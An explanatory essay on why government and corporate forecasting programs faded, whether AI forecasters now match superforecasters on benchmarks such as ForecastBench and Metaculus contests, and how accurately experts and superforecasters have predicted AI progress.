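*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the American intelligence agencies' prediction market ended. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies, took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service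 was outside its research role, and funding ran out in 2020.

The methods that won the ACE tournaments fared no better. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from a prediction poll into a finished report. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues count a dozen forecasting programs that American defense and intelligence research agencies started between 2008 and 2018 in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021). Nearly all had ended by 2021, some because they had run their course and others because they had lost support. Horowitz, who worked on both articles, had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the agencies should have kept these programs.

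Britain started its own system as the American market was closing. Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in April 2020, is a forecasting tournament for officials, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in about a year, and roughly 200 took part regularly. Participants may use only public information, and the site ranks them by accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, explains that the British government wanted better forecasts on long-range subjects that immediate crises tend to push aside.

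The British government does not publish Cosmic Bazaar's results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it forecasts better than ordinary British intelligence reports or whether it has changed any decisions. Participation is modest compared with the American market, which had far more forecasts and still had little influence.

American efforts also continue outside the agencies. The research organization RAND has run a public contest on policy questions with Metaculus. The contest paid $927 to the most accurate forecaster and up to $1,600 to students whose comments identified what would drive events and how that should change the forecast. Paying for reasons as well as accuracy addresses a common complaint that the intelligence market gave officials numbers without the reasoning behind them.

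Ciocca and colleagues had more hope for a national center for epidemic forecasting, which the Biden administration was planning in 2021 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They thought it could become a National Weather Service for contagious disease. Forecasting is such a center's main job, an advantage the intelligence market lacked. The center can also learn quickly, since hospitals report new admissions within days or weeks. But its forecasts, like a central bank's, may affect the outcome, because people who hear that an epidemic will grow may stay at home. A forecast of no change in admissions would be a fair baseline for judging its accuracy.

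### Why organizations stop using them

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 current and former officials how a new forecasting program could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. An answer could count under more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including weak incentives for analysts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
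| Ignorance of how accurate the platforms were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of unfamiliar methods | 8% |

These are opinions about causes, and the researchers found most of the people who gave them through earlier forecasting projects. The officials were probably more familiar with the market and more sympathetic to it than most of their colleagues. But one analyst who never used it said it had looked like a pastime for bored people without real jobs.

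Some officials thought the market's questions were the wrong ones. Making a question precise enough to resolve may remove what a policymaker cares about. In Stastny and Lehner's fictional example, a report warns that a country risks "widespread internal violence", and the market question is whether two groups will clash, with at least 100 deaths in one week, before a given date. A skilled forecaster may answer this well and still tell a minister little about the country's stability. Google had a similar problem with acquisitions, because its lawyers' concerns ruled out the questions executives most wanted answered.

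A more general objection is that better probabilities rarely change a decision. One official argued that most important foreign policy decisions do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Whether the difference matters depends on the cost of acting. A $30 million precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 30%, so it is worth buying at 40% but not at 20%. If the precaution costs $60 million, it is not worth buying at either probability, and an organization that pays for the more accurate forecast gains nothing.

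Prediction markets inside companies can also use a lot of expensive employee time. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland note that a single forecast might cost between $1,000 and $40,000 if 20 employees earning $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on it. They roughly estimate that Google's first market used $1.5 million of employees' time, though the figure could be anywhere from $50,000 to $15 million. A market must also do better than whatever the firm would use instead, and software for forecasting sales has improved since the early studies. Even if a market improves decisions, the gain may be too small for managers to notice before they lose patience with the trial.

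Other evidence suggests that managers do notice the forecasts and dislike them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Executives may prefer that nobody measure a project's prospects before its results are in, or they may already know about the problem and want to keep up morale. They may also have a legal reason, since a forecast that an important project will fail could be inside information that the company has to disclose. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yagudin and colleagues quote, sees a more basic conflict. He thinks managers on a hiring committee often want a candidate who will be an ally, and a market on who would be best for the company would expose this.

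Intelligence staff have similar worries. A market gives a junior analyst's bet the same standing as a senior analyst's, and it records who was wrong. Some of the officials thought middle managers feared both effects. But they were describing other people's motives, and few analysts would admit to this fear themselves.

Fear of exposure explains the four company closures better than it does most other cases. Google's executives tolerated a market that embarrassed them, but it ended when its organizers left. Hewlett-Packard and academics from the California Institute of Technology ran a market that forecast printer sales better than the company's own process, and it seems to have stopped when the collaboration ended. The US intelligence market outlasted its first sponsor, but no office agreed to run it permanently. In each of these cases, forecasting depended on a few enthusiasts and was not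 part of anyone's regular job. Weather services and central banks do not have this problem, because forecasting is an official duty with its own staff and budget.

Many of the officials believed that a senior sponsor would solve both the lack of interest and the lack of incentives. One suggested putting some of the market's forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, because other offices would then want their work to have the same reach. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to cite crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, but opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality. Relying on a sponsor is fragile because senior officials move on, as Google's organizers did.

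Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that company markets fail to last than about any one reason. They advise most firms against starting one and suggest buying forecasts on general subjects from outside; a Metaculus tournament cost about $1,000 to $5,000 at the time. They run a forecasting consultancy, so they benefit if firms take this advice. Outside forecasts also work poorly for questions that only insiders can judge. In a 1990s experiment at Siemens, an internal market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could finish on time.

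## Whether accurate forecasts can now be bought from AI systems

When Yagudin and colleagues advised firms in 2021 to buy forecasts from outside, the forecasters for hire were people. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Prediction markets covered only questions of general interest. Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen now sell AI forecasts on almost any question a customer writes.

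If AI systems match the best human forecasters, an organization could get accurate probabilities without hiring talented people or building good routines, and its rivals could get the same ones. How true that is depends on how the systems work and what kinds of questions they have been tested on.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a "scaffold". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes this as a program that takes the model through a long research process. One of the most accurate comes from a company called Cassi AI. Its system works in five steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026:

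1. The system splits the question into narrower ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current news and data.
3. It discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models each make a forecast and give their reasoning.
5. Another language model analyzes the reasoning and produces the final probability.

Many developers adjust their systems' forecasts with a statistical correction called Platt scaling. It takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a number a, adds a number b, and turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit past results. When b is 0, this is the usual extremizing formula, and setting a to 1.5 turns a forecast of 80% into 89%. In a review of its own studies and about 80 outside sources, Metaculus (2026) reports that the correction lowered AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

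Most of these steps copy what human teams do. Searching many sources serves the same purpose as teammates sharing news, and running several models serves the same purpose as a crowd. The model that reviews the others' reasoning resembles the manager who questioned drafts in Barnes's Canadian intelligence division, and Platt scaling resembles the correction that Mandel and Barnes proposed for that division's cautious forecasts. Even the simple AI forecasters that Metaculus runs for comparison use a prompt much like the ACE training module. It instructs the model to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way, and it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

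The debate over talent and procedure therefore applies to AI systems too, and researchers can measure both there. Until mid-2025, a simple prompt with the newest model regularly finished among the best entries in Metaculus's contests for AI forecasters. Scaffolds then became more important. In autumn 2025, the top five entries with scaffolds beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each entry with the others. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. In spring 2026, the best entry without a scaffold finished only 18th of 173.

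Information matters at least as much. Metaculus cites a test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when it could not search the web. Spending more also went with better results. In a survey of developers, prize winners in autumn 2025 reported making about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with 7 for the others, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The top 15 still spent only about $1.40 a question, a tiny fraction of what a forecast from a company's internal market can cost in employees' time.

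Other developers can easily copy an AI system's forecasting skill. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best AI forecasters in the spring 2026 contest, using models that anyone can rent. Reaching the top did not require the rare expertise or decades of institutional memory that ECMWF needed in weather forecasting.

AI forecasters still make mistakes that a careful person would not. Developers told Metaculus of systems that mistook an open question for a settled one and answered with near certainty. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds that AI forecasters cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville had also doubted that they could produce new insights, but dropped that objection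 after they solved important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville thinks their main advantage over people is how much research they can do and how fast. An AI forecaster can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, and Preseen's system worked through Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer one question.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's contest, ForecastBench, is the main source for the claim that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters. According to *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the contest uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by applying templates to regularly updated records such as share prices or protest counts. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least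 10% by a given date. The rest are "market questions", which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events.

In the first round, in July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every language model, and the best models only matched a survey of ordinary people. By May 2026, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, where looking up records and calculating base rates helps most. In July 2026, the institute reported that Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

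The organizers now publish scores on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √E), where E is the average squared error after an adjustment for difficulty. Perfect foresight scores 100, and forecasting 50% every time scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation. A score of 68.9 corresponds to an E of about 0.097.

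The Forecasting Research Institute describes the leading AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, but that does not prove there is none. The institute says its results are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

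### The old human baseline

Good Judgment disputes this finding in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores are old, dating from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the ACE experiments had shown that teamwork makes people more accurate.

ForecastBench shows that AI systems now match the median of superforecasters who each made one quick forecast, but an organization that hires superforecasters would normally get a team that discusses the question and updates its answer.

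The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in October Harford described these forecasts as still being gathered. Meanwhile, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with a market, not with AI. It scores forecasts of 16 races from the day before the November election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 if the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican won. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, so a single national swing could explain much of their lead.

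### Market questions and the visible price

Every participant in ForecastBench, human or AI, sees a market question's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a participant could do well on these questions by repeating the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting the visible market price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index for market questions. ForecastBench's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, still worse than copying it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price.

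That addition is uncertain. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that 442 did clearly worse than the price and none did clearly better. The test is demanding because no participant had seen the newer price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, and both would pass a test that considered them alone. Dominus considers that test fair because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on many of the same questions, so luck may partly explain why it was chosen.

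Outside ForecastBench, AI systems also rely on market prices. By Good Judgment's account, the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on past Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and found it as accurate as the market. The system's explanations listed market prices as a main source. An AI system can forecast accurately by copying a good market price, but an organization that can already see that price gains nothing by paying for the copy.

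Alexander met one founder who said an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A profit like that is direct evidence that the forecaster beat market prices, because a trader who only agrees with the market earns nothing. But winners are more likely than losers to tell such stories at conferences, so a fair test would need the results of everyone who tried.

### Contests against living opponents

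Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by recruiting people every season. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes its contest for AI forecasters, which offers $175,000 a year in prizes. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions, 99 of them in spring 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI forecasters could not see those forecasts and submitted theirs in the last 90 minutes, so they had slightly more recent news.

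Metaculus chose the ten best AI forecasters by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not help an entry into the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two results with

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that happened. If the AI team gave it 70% and the professionals gave it 75%, the score is −6.9. An average of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

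| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from 0 |

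The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The AI team made no clear progress for a year and then closed almost the whole gap with the professionals. In the last two seasons, chance could easily explain the professionals' remaining lead. But nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI forecaster in spring, and four did in summer. Many top forecasters now use AI for research, so the professionals are not a purely human baseline.

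Large teams of AI forecasters did worse than small ones. In summer, the top ten together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten did better than the best single entry, but scores fell as teams grew beyond that. Weak members lowered the average, as they had in the Kickstarter contest. An organization buying AI forecasts would do better to combine a few proven systems than to use every system on sale.

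AI forecasters also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament designed mainly for people. They cannot win prize money, but their scores count. In spring 2026 Preseen's system came third. On 20 August, during the summer season, an AI forecaster called laertes led with 661 points against 621 for the best person, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won the season, the first time one had done so.

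First place in one season depends partly on luck, and de Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match. Software may also gain from answering every question and continually updating its forecasts, which is hard for people with jobs, but a customer would benefit from those advantages too. Together, the Cup and FutureEval are stronger evidence than ForecastBench that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months.

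### Questions that begin with "if"

Organizations often need conditional forecasts. A ministry considering a new rule, for example, wants to know what will happen if it adopts the rule and what will happen if it does not. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute believed that AI systems had probably improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell conditional forecasts, though nobody has yet shown that AI systems are as good at these as at the forecasts measured in contests.

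Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of a country's factories are risky, with a 20% chance of an accident, and half are safe, with a 4% chance. An inspection halves the chance of an accident at any factory. The ministry inspects 90% of the risky factories and 10% of the safe ones. Inspected factories then have a 9.2% chance of an accident, and the others have a 5.6% chance. An accurate forecaster would report that accidents are more likely at inspected factories, and a careless reader would conclude that inspections cause accidents.

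Forecasting each kind of factory separately removes the error, because inspection lowers the risk within each group. Real decisions involve more than one such factor. Ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for software. Alexander says at least one company already uses a method like this, but no study shows how well it works.

Researchers can't rerun history to see what would have followed a different decision, so the institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play it out many times and compare the results with the AI system's forecast. A game is much simpler than an economy, but it can show whether a system confuses the effects of a decision with things that only tend to accompany it.

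### Long horizons and rare events

The contests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts more than a year ahead. ForecastBench collects forecasts on dataset questions at eight horizons, from a week to ten years. The three longest are three, five and ten years, and because the first round was in July 2024, none of those forecasts will resolve before July 2027. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months.

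Old questions can quickly test an AI system's long-range forecasting skill only if the model knows nothing after the date of the forecast. A model trained on recent text may already know who won a past war, and telling it to ignore that knowledge does not work reliably. Metaculus cites a study in which models told to pretend they lacked later information had Brier scores 52% different from those of models that really lacked it. Tetlock could wait 25 years to score his experts, but no organization will still be using today's AI systems 25 years from now.

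Another gap is in questions that lack useful records. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include some that can be answered from sports or climate databases, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. In Dominus's data, about half of the market questions already had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

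When events are rare, adding questions would only slowly make it clearer which system is more accurate. Suppose one system gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Even if the second is right, there is about a one in five chance that at most one disaster happens, and one is the number to expect from the first system's forecasts. People could not tell from a contest of the usual size which system to trust, although the second implies three times as much danger.

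### What the buyer still has to supply

Two organizations that subscribe to the same AI forecaster can get very different forecasts because each decides what to ask. Whether a supplier's country will hold an election may matter less than whether a particular factory there will close. Cheap forecasts make it practical to ask many versions of a question, and de Neufville argues that decision-makers need this because a single probability does not tell them what would make the event more or less likely. Organizations can also publish the forecasts they buy. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, did this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, along with the AI systems' explanations.

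Staff who buy a forecast can also miss the thinking that goes into making one. Harford compares this to a student having a language model write an essay that was meant to make the student think. Scenario exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to work through unlikely possibilities, and a number from a vendor does not replace that. This argument would be weak for a firm that only needs a sales estimate, but stronger for a ministry that has to prepare for a war.

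Private information probably creates the largest difference between buyers. AI forecasters depend heavily on what they can search, and a vendor's system searches only public sources unless the customer gives it more. The engineers at Siemens who bet that their project would be late knew things that no website reported. A firm could let an AI system read its internal documents, although secrecy rules would prevent many intelligence agencies from sending theirs to a vendor. The documents may also be misleading, because employees who hide a delay from their boss are unlikely to write it down where the software will find it. An organization's incentive problems can therefore distort a purchased forecast too.

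Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. An organization that buys AI forecasts could similarly improve them by adding its own analysts' judgment, as long as the analysts have information the software lacks.

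Buyers also still have to score the forecasts themselves. None of the ten best AI forecasters in the spring contest was clearly better than the other nine, even with 297 scored questions, so a customer with 30 questions cannot tell which vendor is best. A track record is more useful for measuring calibration, which the buyer can correct afterwards. The record goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the model, but an unchanged model can also lose accuracy. Metaculus cites a study in which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

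Organizations that buy similar systems may also make the same mistakes. In the spring contest, nine of the ten highest-ranked developers who answered Metaculus's survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Some developers already try to reduce this risk. The best open-source entry included Grok partly because its forecasts differed from the other models' forecasts.

Governments and companies would gain less from comparing their forecasts if they all bought them from the same AI vendor. If five agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error to 44% of a single agency's. If they all use one vendor and the correlation rises to 0.9, the average still has 92% of the error, and agreement among the five provides little more evidence than one agency's forecast. Market prices could also lose some of their value as an independent check if AI forecasters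 rely on prices while traders rely on AI forecasters.

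## How well the progress of AI has been forecast

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, wars and bond yields. A government institute that tests or regulates advanced AI would need forecasts about AI, such as how soon a system could help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers have only recently been able to check whether skill at political questions carries over to AI. The largest early test dates from 2022.

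### The 2022 tournament

That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in these fields. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accurate predictions and for arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

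By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
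| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. Some people outside the tournament had forecast this more accurately. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a 2022 bet on the same result, in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance at 16%. The tournament's four errors are probably not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve.

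The superforecasters' caution served them better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured, the specialists by more.

Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. General forecasting skill therefore seems to carry over to new subjects to some extent, though superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI.

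Combining forecasts helped, as it had in the political tournaments. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that moved slowly.

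The institute also found that the correlations between people's forecasting accuracy over three years and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. An agency whose advisers disagree about the risk of extinction therefore cannot yet settle the matter by checking who forecast test scores more accurately. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

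### A panel that forecasts every month

A single tournament shows what people believed in one year. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and plans to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The organizers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

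Each survey has five or six questions on subjects such as test scores, electricity use and investment. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and LEAP offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities, but many of its questions ask for a quantity. For these, forecasters give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If the forecast for percentile τ is q and the outcome is x, the penalty is

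τ(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x is below it.

Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a test score is 20. If the score is 33, the penalty is 0.75 × 13, or 9.75. If it is 10, the penalty is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. The penalty per point is three times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high, so forecasters do best by naming the figure they think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below.

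LEAP plans to resolve some questions by asking the panel later, because no outside facts can settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted the answers to one such question in the first LEAP report. The question asked what share of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030, and the institute presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

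LEAP's early forecasts of AI abilities have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks worse than it was because, as a reader commented, the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the others had solved together.

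The panel also underestimated progress in AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median date by which each group expected an AI system to beat the superforecasters' score on that benchmark: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The survey came out in February 2026, and by July the institute was reporting a probable tie. Alexander notes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected the milestone in 2026 or 2027. Many panelists had said that an early AI win would prove little, because the human score dated from 2024.

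### The Millennium Prize Problems

The clearest conflict between LEAP's forecasts and later events came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

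In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Within 15 months of the survey, AI had produced solutions to two of the six problems that were still unsolved when it was taken.

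Even so, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay institute accepts it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, had read those rules and gave 2% for 2027. His squared error will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the experts' median. He will deserve the better score for reading the rules, but the scores will also make the experts look too optimistic about AI, when they were in fact too pessimistic. The 2030 question may also resolve "no", because seven years passed between publication and the award in the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture.

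Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might be within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities relied on mathematicians' record of solving one problem in 25 years. At that constant rate, the chance that anyone would solve another between the survey and the end of 2030 is 1 − e^(−5.3/25), or about 19%, close to the panel's figure for AI. But a rate estimated from a single success is very uncertain, and this one describes mathematicians who did not have AI.

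Forecasters have sometimes given substantial probability to progress in AI mathematics that did not happen. A Metaculus question asked how many problems the official FrontierMath Open Problems index, a list of unsolved research problems, would show as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. Its 118 forecasters gave two or more a probability of about 37%, and the answer was one or fewer.

### Panels against trend lines

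*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, argued that people might be able to forecast AI because longer-term progress in many technical fields has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. If AI progress is similarly regular, an organization could forecast it by extrapolating the trend, without consulting a panel of experts.

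The best-known trend line for AI progress comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs each AI system six times on every task, and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success according to how long a task takes the experts. The "80% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 80%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

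Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon. If the horizon today is H and doubles every d days, the trend forecast for t days ahead is H × 2^(t/d).

LEAP asked its panel about the 80% horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The table compares the panel's medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, with the formula's results from that starting point.

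| Forecast | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 185 days | 3.9 hours | July 2027 |
| Doubling every 135 days | 5.6 hours | March 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 matched the slowest of the three trends. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which even the fastest trend would not have reached until September. The median expert expected growth to slow sharply on the way to 8 hours. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of more than two years.

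Such a slowdown could still happen, and there are reasons to distrust the trend line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a line fitted to the easier stretch may overestimate later progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 210 days, that would move the date of the 8-hour mark by about eight months, much less than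 the gap between the trend and the experts' forecasts.

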